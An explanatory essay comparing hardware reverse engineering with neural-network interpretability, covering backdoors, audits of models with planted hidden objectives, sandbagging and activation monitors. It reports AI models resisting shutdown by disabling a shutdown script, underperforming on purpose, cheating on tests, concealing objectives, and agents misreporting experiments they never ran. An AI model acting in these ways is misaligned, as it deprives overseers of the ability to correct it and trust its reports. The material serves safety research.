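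In a neural network running as ordinary software, the weights and the arithmetic determine the output, apart from small rounding differences, so there are no hidden connections of this kind. The closer parallel is the lack of a designer. Engineers divide a circuit into parts, limit how those parts interact and repeat this at higher levels, because otherwise they couldn't design it. Thompson didn't require any of this and wasn't surprised that the circuit's wiring showed no modularity. Training a neural network likewise rewards good outputs, and a readable structure emerges only if it helps produce them or if the developers require it.

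### Neural networks made of gates

A differentiable logic-gate network is trained like a neural network but ends up as a circuit of ordinary gates. In the original version, from 2022, each neuron receives two inputs through randomly chosen wires, which stay fixed, and training decides which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes. Training works by making many small adjustments, and nobody can turn an AND gate slightly into an OR gate. As *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the solution has two parts. Each gate becomes a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1, so that a AND b becomes ab, as in the algebraic method for multipliers. The neuron then computes a mixture of all 16 formulas, which *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) writes as

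```
output = p1·f1(a, b) + p2·f2(a, b) + ... + p16·f16(a, b)
```

The shares p1 to p16 add up to 1, and training adjusts them. Suppose a neuron is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR. For a = 1 and b = 0, the three gates give 0, 1 and 1, so the neuron outputs 0.3. After training, the developer keeps only the gate with the largest share, so this neuron becomes an AND gate and outputs 0 for the same inputs.

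The result is a flat netlist that no designer wrote, so chip analysts' tools work on it directly. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three-layer networks with 50 to 300 gates per layer on data such as credit and income records. They then used a SAT solver to look for two people who differed only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, but received different predictions. They checked only predictions above a chosen confidence level, and searched to find the lowest level at which no such pair existed.

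This search finished within the eight-hour limit for most of the networks. The exceptions were the German credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, or 450 to 900 gates in total. LOCA's proofs covered thousands of gates and took minutes or less, so the number of gates alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is. Like the SAT attack on a locked chip, the fairness check works without anyone understanding the circuit.

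Researchers who develop these networks often go further and call them understandable. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) describes the final model as a "human-readable logical formula". That description is fair for very small circuits. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained gates to act as a rule that each cell in a grid applies to itself and its neighbours. One rule learned this way uses six gates, one of them redundant, to produce a checkerboard pattern, and a person can work through all six in a few minutes.

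In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that logic doesn't by itself make a model readable. Wentworth's example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. The diagram looks clear because its parts have familiar names. Replacing the names with random strings would leave the mathematics unchanged, but a reader would have to work out what each part stood for. Wentworth considers this the whole task of interpretability, and argues that it is just as hard for a logical model as for a neural network.

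Flat netlists strongly support the first half of this argument, because they are pure logic and still hard to read. In the LOCA developers' test, a language model also answered far more questions correctly from compressed descriptions of a circuit, although all the descriptions contained the same logic.

The second half of Wentworth's argument is less convincing. A commenter on his post accepts the main point but objects that size matters too, since five unnamed parts are easier to work out than 5,000, even if a trillion would be as hopeless as a quadrillion. Wentworth also leaves out an advantage of gates. An analyst who thinks that a group of gates adds two numbers can prove it for every input, whereas an explanation of an ordinary network usually leaves some of its behaviour unaccounted for. The proof establishes that the group does nothing else, though it doesn't reveal what the numbers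 stand for.

Accuracy is another obstacle. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, describe logic networks as "easier to trust but harder to improve", because the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. They use distillation, which trains the logic network on both the correct answers and the probabilities an ordinary network gives to each answer. This improved accuracy by up to 15% across 20 classification tasks, though the benefit varied. They measured accuracy, the number of gate operations and model size, but not how well a person can understand the result. Understanding the logic network would not necessarily explain the ordinary one either, since distillation copies the ordinary network's outputs and not how it produces them.

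Two experiments from 2026 show that units in a neural network can match logic gates while doing little or no logic. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) compared neurons in ordinary networks with the 16 two-input gates. Many neurons matched a gate exactly, but most of those matched the gate that always outputs 1, whatever its inputs. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) built units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B" into a 12-layer language model. The model used these units throughout, and they supplied 30% to 47% of the feed-forward output in each layer reported. But only the first layer combined the two inputs in an informative way. In later layers, many units had one input that hardly changed, which made them similar to an AND gate that passes on one input because the other is stuck at 1.

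A developer can instead require the network to use real logic. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) aims to train ordinary networks that exactly compute combinations of AND, XOR and OR, for tasks with a yes-or-no answer and inputs that are already bits. With images or sentences, the harder problem is often finding out which property of the input a bit represents.

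### Jane Street's neural network

Jane Street's puzzle network has the opposite combination of properties. It consists of neurons and weights, but a person built it to carry out a known algorithm. Jane Street's undated account says the firm had the idea "early last year" and published the puzzle "last February", which probably means February 2025, but *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, a solver's write-up from May 2026, gives February 2026. The firm's account is the better source, but its wording leaves some doubt about the year.

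Alex, the student whose solution Jane Street describes, began with the last two layers. They compare 16 whole numbers with 16 stored ones. If v is a calculated number, x is the stored one, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero, each comparison is

```
ReLU(v - x - 1) - 2·ReLU(v - x) + ReLU(v - x + 1)
```

| v − x | First term | Second term | Third term | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
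| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

The last neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if every number matches. Alex now knew what the rest of the network had to produce, but not how. He traced connections for hours without finding a part he recognised.

He then tried to have a program solve the network as a set of equations, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether its input was negative. It ran without finishing, so he simplified the network:

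1. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a value. He merged these with the neurons they copied, merged neurons with identical inputs, and removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number. This cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.
2. He calculated the largest and smallest value each node could have. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, with one variable for each value that each node could take. This gave 200,000 variables.
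3. After a day, the solver had reduced these to 20,000 and could go no further.

Every step preserved what the network computed, but none explained it. Alex then considered what kind of puzzle someone would set. It had to be solvable, but a solver would probably have cracked a network of random weights, so he inferred that the designer had chosen a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash function. The layer widths supported this idea, since they repeated every 48 layers, 32 times in all. Alex fed in some text, compared the numbers reaching the last two layers with the output of several common hash functions, and found that MD5 matched.

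This guess about the designer got Alex further than simplification had, because it gave him a known algorithm to compare with the network. He could record how each variable in MD5 changed during a calculation, then search the 32 blocks for neurons with the same sequence of values. This let him match every neuron to part of the algorithm. He also found that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, and traced the error to a circuit in the first seven layers that stored the input's length incorrectly. Jane Street hadn't known about this bug. A few matching outputs had been good evidence for MD5 but hadn't proved that the network computed it for every input.

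Understanding the network still didn't let him reverse MD5. Hints in the puzzle suggested that the answer was two lowercase English words, so he tried pairs of words until one gave the right hash. A list of the 10,000 most common words had failed earlier, but a longer list worked. The answer was "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* describes a much shorter method, which reads the 16 stored numbers from the second-to-last layer, treats them as an MD5 hash and tests likely phrases against it. This ignores 2,719 of the network's 2,721 layers and takes about a second. But the phrases came from Sutton's essay, and the first one tested was its title, so the write-up doesn't show how someone who didn't already suspect the answer would have found it.

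## Finding hidden behaviours in neural networks

The people who solved Jane Street's neural network puzzle knew that someone had hidden an answer in it. An auditor checking a language model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and neither does an analyst searching a netlist for a Trojan. Researchers often call a backdoor in a neural network a Trojan too, but the comparison with hardware fits some parts of the problem much better than others.

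### Trigger, payload and inserter

*Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* (Pan and Mishra, 2022) lists three similarities between AI Trojans and hardware Trojans. Both combine a rare trigger with a small payload, both leave normal behaviour unchanged until the attacker supplies certain inputs, and a rogue employee or an outside supplier can insert either.

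The idea of a trigger carries over best from hardware to neural networks, although networks can recognise a wider range of triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives examples ranging from a single word to a sentence structure or a writing style. Triggers learned from examples are also less exact than a comparison of 64 bits, which practically never fires by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to behave oddly in certain contexts, for example by mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. The odd behaviour also appeared in 0.14% of answers to other prompts.

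The idea of a small payload fits less well. A hardware Trojan's payload consists of gates that an analyst could point to and remove. Developers often change a language model with a low-rank adapter, which replaces a weight matrix W with

```
W' = W + BA
```

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 64, B and A together contain about 524,000 numbers, but adding their product can change all 16.8 million entries of W. The change is small in the sense that it takes few numbers to describe. However, no weight belongs only to the payload, and an auditor who has W' but not W can't simply subtract one from the other to isolate the change. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which describes a multi-year US intelligence research programme, call complete removal of such Trojans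 an unsolved problem.

Attackers can insert Trojans in more ways than Pan and Mishra list. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether they target the training data, the model, software libraries, individual neurons or the hardware. An attacker who plants examples in public training data doesn't need access to the network.

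Hidden behaviours may also arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, which arise when a network learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that someone could later exploit. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses two cases in language models. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it couldn't run. Engineers can check a chip for accidental faults against its specification, but no specification lists a language model's correct answer to every prompt.

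Pan and Mishra also note that network Trojans mainly cause wrong predictions, while hardware Trojans can leak information or disable a system. This was a fair description of image classifiers, but the difference shrinks once a network writes software. In *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to put weaknesses into code that scores other AI systems.

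| Part | Hardware Trojan | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Gates that detect a rare condition | Anything the network can recognise |
| Payload | Added or altered gates | Changes spread over many weights |
| Rarity | As rare as the attacker likes | From a secret input to an everyday habit |
| Reference | Trusted RTL, layout or chip | At best, an earlier version or a set of similar networks |
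| Inserter | Employee, supplier or factory | The same, anyone who can influence the training data, or nobody |

### Earlier versions as a partial reference

TrojAI's teams could sometimes compare a suspect network with a collection of reference networks. Statistical tests of the weights worked best in that situation and on small networks. On larger networks, trigger inversion was slower but arguably more successful. This method works backwards from the network to an input that makes it misbehave. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible texts to search.

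Developers usually make a new language model by training an older one further, so an auditor can use the older model as something closer to a golden reference. Equivalence checking would be pointless, since the new model is supposed to behave differently. The auditor has to separate the unwanted changes from the intended ones, and comparing the models won't reveal a fault that both share.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible next token, which can reveal a change even in text unrelated to the hidden behaviour. On models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two other methods, one based on a language model and one on sparse autoencoders. Both found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini. But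 when a model was trained to assume the user was a woman, both methods missed the assumption because it seldom showed in the answers to the 1,000 test prompts, and reported side effects of the training instead.

The comparison tool can also show differences that the models don't have. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, and it is meant to reveal features that only one of them has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which a gap between shared and exclusive features appeared with a small dictionary. The gap disappeared with a larger dictionary and fewer underlying factors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) accordingly treats such comparisons as a first step, to be checked by other methods.

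### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a network to approve or reject loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the network approves it. This backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm with a practical running time can distinguish the network from one the company trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can see.

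A company can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier it supplies to a bank if the bank can only run the network on inputs of its choice. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The altered network reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and it changes its answer if the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so nobody without it can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. An auditor who could read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

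The other result holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The company follows the agreed training procedure and rigs only the random numbers. To detect this, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices.

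The forum post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* cites this work as a reason to reverse engineer neural networks completely. That conclusion doesn't follow for the backdoors in the second result, because no efficient method of reading the weights would find them.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such backdoors are possible when training adjusts every layer, as it normally does. They also didn't show that the backdoor in the second result survives further training. The company activates this backdoor by adding the same secret numbers to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can use it too.

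Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with many layers. The altered and honest networks are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. However, the first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. The key is also more limited, letting its holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides.

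Kaneko proved a limit on attackers who can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples. Any training procedure that installs a trigger this way can also learn the trigger condition, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it to get a working copy of that condition. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume attackers who control the random numbers or the weights. The result doesn't help an auditor begin looking for a backdoor, because the procedure requires examples of inputs that set it off.

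An owner can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise, but too much noise ruins the network's ordinary answers.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

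Worst-case theorems don't determine how hard it is to find the behaviours that ordinary training produces. Researchers study that difficulty by planting a behaviour in a language model and asking people or AI agents to find it.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases and to conceal why. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

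With both kinds of access, it is hard to tell how much the weights contributed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having AI agents audit a version of the same model. In the paper's tool, one language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

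Agents that could search only the early training documents often found the invented ones almost at once, and the tool didn't help them. Agents with the tool but no training data sometimes identified the cause, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. According to the website Noqta, the success rates were 12% to 15% with the tool and under 3% without it. Sparse autoencoders didn't help in either case. For example, they showed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected the behaviours.

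The descriptions that a natural language autoencoder produces can contain false claims, so an auditor has to check them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the correct answer for a hidden objective is known only when researchers planted the objective, so an auditor of a commercial model has no known answer to check against. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims, but found that training the autoencoder for longer could make it worse at some audits.

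Sheshadri and colleagues tested more behaviours, 14 in all. They planted these in different ways to make 56 models, and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
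| Chat, plus many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the agent's tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Tools that use the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

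Every model in that experiment had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't reflect how often clean models would raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify those two.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly classifying all three clean ones as underperforming. They then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Guessing at random would have done better on average. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved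 clean ones too. A developer could therefore use this training to remove the problem without being able to tell which models had it.

### Planted and natural behaviours

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find because researchers add it at the end of training, with data about little else. Szablewski and colleagues tested this on 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, then applied four methods of reading activations. The results varied greatly with the training method. Models that learned the behaviour as part of a normal training stage were often harder to read, and models that learned it from another model's answers were generally much harder. Success on one set of test models is therefore weak evidence about other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool that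 helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

Kane and colleagues tested their method on both kinds. The auditor trains the model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small, random share p of the adjustable parameters change. If the model already has the behaviour, it should need fewer parameters to show it openly. The score is

```
R = behaviour after training a share p / behaviour after training all of them
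```

On five pairs of models, this method distinguished the model with a planted behaviour from its clean counterpart, which ten questioning tricks couldn't do. It also distinguished Gemma, which tends to express distress, from two other models. For Qwen3.6, R at 5% was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for lashing out at the user or recommending hard drugs.

The Qwen result is less conclusive than the Gemma one, because false claims about code may be easier to teach than behaviour that safety training discourages. Comparing different models on the same behaviour, as with Gemma, avoids that problem. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must still guess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

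### Activation monitors and chip fingerprints

Some monitors read a network's activations while it runs, much as fingerprinting measures a chip's power use. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies the activations by fixed weights, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Developers choose the weights using examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers.

The network's owner has a much better signal than the chip analyst. A probe can read each activation separately and almost exactly, and manufacturing variation isn't a problem. But activations vary widely across innocent conversations, and measuring the same conversation again doesn't reduce this variation.

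Taylor and colleagues' probes correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models, where questioning had failed to expose it. The probes also raised false alarms on clean models with harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors struggled to choose a threshold because they lacked suitable innocent answers for comparison. Chip analysts similarly need trusted chips to compare against.

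Even a correct reading can have an innocent cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests for AI models.

A planted behaviour can leave traces even when nothing has triggered it, just as a dormant hardware Trojan can still draw power. Szablewski and colleagues looked for such traces in the activations, using prompts unrelated to the trigger. The traces were enough to identify the behaviour in some models, but the same methods found little in others that showed the behaviour just as often when triggered.

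## The argument from chips to neural networks, premise by premise

The history of chip analysis suggests a pessimistic argument about neural networks. This version is a reconstruction, not any one researcher's published position:

1. Chips are easier to understand than neural networks, because they have exact logic, known parts and human designers.
2. Decades of work have not produced a program that can explain a large chip automatically.
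3. The main reason is technical difficulty.
4. The same difficulty affects neural networks.

Therefore, a complete explanation of a large network is unlikely soon.

Olah comes close to the first premise, since he expects explaining a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. But he doesn't draw the pessimistic conclusion, and points out that people can often eventually understand very large programs, even a compiled operating system.

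### Whether chips are easier to understand

Chips are certainly easier to prove things about, and designers reuse standard parts that an analyst can look for.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described some other advantages of networks to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Researchers can read every number in a network, rerun it under identical conditions and change one thing at a time. For example, they can ask a language model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge.

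Nanda was comparing networks with brains, and networks have a smaller advantage over chips. A physical chip is hard to experiment on, but an analyst with its netlist can simulate it and change any gate, as Jonas and Kording did with the 6502.

A network's calculation is also short. According to Nanda, a language model has perhaps 100 layers, so it can take at most about 100 steps in sequence before it outputs a word. A processor running at a billion ticks a second takes that many steps in a ten-millionth of a second. To reason for longer, the model has to write down intermediate results, usually in a human language.

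This helped Nanda's team find out why a model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish maths problems it had been assigned. When the team told it in the prompt that shutdown mattered more than the problems, it stopped resisting. Chip analysts have no evidence comparable to a model's written reasoning.

But written reasoning can mislead. Nanda describes models that gave contradictory answers when researchers swapped the order of two chemical elements in a question, though the models' reasoning never mentioned the order. Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning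 of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Working out what a small part computes is therefore easier in a chip than in a neural network, though interpreting what that computation represents may be harder. The team that analysed the iPhone's Maggie chip needed a signal-processing expert to interpret its equations, whereas a model trained on human text largely represents things that already have names.

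### Whether anyone was trying to explain whole chips

The second premise is true of the public record. The 2026 review found no automated way to get from a netlist to an understanding of the design, and the largest circuit LOCA recovered is tiny by commercial standards. But this is weaker evidence that full recovery is impossible if few people were attempting it.

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* is Nanda's 2022 write-up of how Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering, described his field. According to Yona, trying to recover a whole program rigorously is a "massive waste of time". The analyst usually wants one function or one vulnerability in a file of many megabytes, and tries to translate as few instructions as possible.

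Yona runs a program on many inputs, guesses how its author might have written it, and looks for evidence that would distinguish between the guesses. Suppose a block of code does a lot of floating-point multiplication, and the code that handles images calls it. Neither fact alone would be enough to identify what the block does, but together they make it very likely that it decompresses images.

In another example, an analyst wants to find where Photoshop checks its serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, so the analyst sets the program to pause at every instruction that can open one, enters a wrong number and sees where it stops. The chain of function calls leading to that instruction shows where to look for the check.

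Yona said that beginners get lost in details, while experts make educated guesses and examine details only once they know which ones matter. The experts still need to know how the machine works at the lowest level. This is one person's account, mostly of software, and Nanda takes responsibility for any mistakes in the notes. But the account fits the work on chips, where people recovered passwords and locking keys without understanding the rest of the circuit.

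Yona's account doesn't make full recovery look any easier, since experts avoid it because of the effort it takes. His shortcuts also need a starting point, such as the pop-up. Someone checking a chip for a Trojan, or a language model for an unknown hidden behaviour, may have no such clue.

### Difficulty, secrecy and labour

The third premise is that progress has been slow because the problem is technically difficult. Karadağ and colleagues put more weight on missing data, legal uncertainty and the lack of shared tools. But some of the difficulty is technical, because researchers have long been able to synthesise open-source processors and analyse the netlists freely, and they still struggled to separate control logic from datapaths.

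LOCA suggests that another part was a shortage of skilled labour. It recovered readable RTL from circuits without any change in the law or new source of commercial netlists. It added plausible guesses from language models and a good way of dividing the circuit. This worked on small designs, so it is only weak evidence of how far labour alone would go on a large one.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle in research on neural networks. Anyone can download large open-weight models and experiment on them, though the leading companies keep the weights of their best models private. Few people work in either field. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse engineering networks.

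### Whether networks share the difficulty

Interpreting neural networks poses at least as many technical obstacles as reverse engineering chips, and some are new. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, list superposition, the persistent errors of sparse dictionaries, and the growing use of models that act over many steps with outside tools. They also mention self-repair. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the disabled part can look less important than it was.

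One objection to the fourth premise is that a network may tolerate an approximate explanation. If an explanation of a chip covers 10,000 gates and has an independent 99.9% chance of being right about each one, the chance that it is right about all of them is about 1 in 22,000. A single mistake can be serious, because two swapped cells were enough to give every program full privileges on the Ibex processor. A network, however, usually spreads its work over many weights, so a few small mistakes may hardly change its output.

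How much this helps depends on what the explanation is for. Wiblin suggested picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safeguards. But he asked Nanda whether deception could be present in the 10%, or even the 1%, that nobody understands. Nanda agreed that interpretability can't give guarantees, and said we shouldn't expect any other approach to safety to give them either.

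The objection therefore holds for ordinary behaviour but is weak for rare behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model held up moderately well under a short search for damaging combinations but failed completely under a longer one. An explanation that is accurate on average can likewise fail on the few inputs an attacker would choose.

### The optimistic argument

The same history also supports an optimistic argument:

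1. Solvers and libraries have made parts of chip analysis routine.
2. Checking a proposed explanation is much easier than finding one.
3. AI agents can propose explanations in large numbers, which removes the shortage of labour.
4. The same approach works on neural networks.

Therefore, researchers could explain large networks much sooner than the slow progress on chips suggests.

The first premise is true for adders, counters and other standard parts. Nanda took a similar plan for networks from the conversation with Yona. A researcher would train a toy model to do one task, work out how the model does it, and search a real network for the same pattern. Nanda calls a match non-rigorous evidence. Similarly, structural matching in a netlist can find something that looks like an adder but can't prove that it adds.

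Agents already do some of this work on neural networks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire had agents write descriptions of individual neurons. The researchers then tested whether the descriptions could predict when and how strongly a neuron fires, and whether they could be used to write new texts that activate it.

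Nanda gave Wiblin two reasons to think interpretability might be easier to automate than other AI research. Most interpretability experiments need little computing power, and they use small new programs, which coding assistants handle better than huge old ones. But assessing the results takes judgement, and a misaligned AI might sabotage the work.

Judging the work of AI agents is already a problem. In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan says that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing what the agents had done. Some agents claimed to have tested a network by removing parts of it when their code showed they hadn't. Tan's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The system also uses agents, which Tan says researchers don't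 yet have the tools to evaluate.

LOCA can tolerate mistakes by its agents because an equivalence check rejects wrong RTL. Without a comparable check for neural networks, adding agents would produce more explanations but no reliable way to reject the wrong ones. The optimistic argument therefore depends mainly on whether such a check exists.

### What could replace an equivalence proof

An equivalence proof needs an exact description of what the circuit should do. Nobody has such a description for a large language model, but a small network with a simple task can show what a substitute might look like.

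In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, presents small networks trained on such tasks. One family reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. For a list of two numbers, x0 and x1, that is simply the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this by hand, with two neurons, p and q:

```
after reading x0:   p  = ReLU(x0)             q  = ReLU(-x0)
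after reading x1:   p' = ReLU(-p + q + x1)    q' = ReLU(p - q - x1)
scores:             first = p' - q'           second = q' - p'
```

p − q equals x0 whatever the sign of x0. So p' is ReLU(x1 − x0) and q' is ReLU(x0 − x1), which makes the first score x1 − x0 and the second x0 − x1. The first position has the higher score exactly when x0 is less than x1. This proof covers every input, much like a proof for an adder.

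The trained network has the same design and 10 parameters, but its weights don't cancel exactly. For some inputs, its decision depends on two coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes a mistake on about one input in 13,000, when the two input numbers are almost the same. ARC calculated this rate from the weights, without running the network on any examples, and calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate.

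ARC has two ways of judging these estimates. One compares an estimate with the result of testing random inputs for the same computing cost. The other, called surprise accounting, counts how many coincidences the explanation has to take from the weights:

| What ARC checked in the 10-parameter network | Surprise |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
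| Which of two coefficients is larger, in four regions of the input | 4 bits |
| That two coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 (2^11), in two other regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select its weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. Listing the regions would not work for a deep network, because their number grows exponentially with depth.

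The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one. Others track the maximum with one recent number left out, which is the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest.

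ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones, or use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. ARC would regard doing as well as random testing on the trained network as a major breakthrough.

The contrast with chips is striking even though parameters and gates aren't equivalent units, because LOCA's proofs cover circuits of thousands of gates. Random testing is also hard to beat for common behaviour. In *predicting a network without running*, an entrant in a contest to predict a network's average output reports that sampling remained the best approach in the first phase. Sampling becomes hopeless for events as rare as a Trojan's trigger. ARC names estimating low probabilities as one application of its work.

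A mechanistic estimate, like the SAT attack on a locked chip, might not explain anything to a person. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse models, proposes checks that stay closer to human explanations. A researcher could replace a feature's real activations with the ones its description predicts, then see whether the network still performs as well. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher could alter everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. These weaker tests also lack the clear verdict of an equivalence check.

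### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that near-complete reverse engineering is still far off, and their team at Google DeepMind no longer makes it the main goal. They now start with a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a task on today's models to measure progress towards solving it. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning. Like Yona, they want to know which part of the system matters before they examine it closely.

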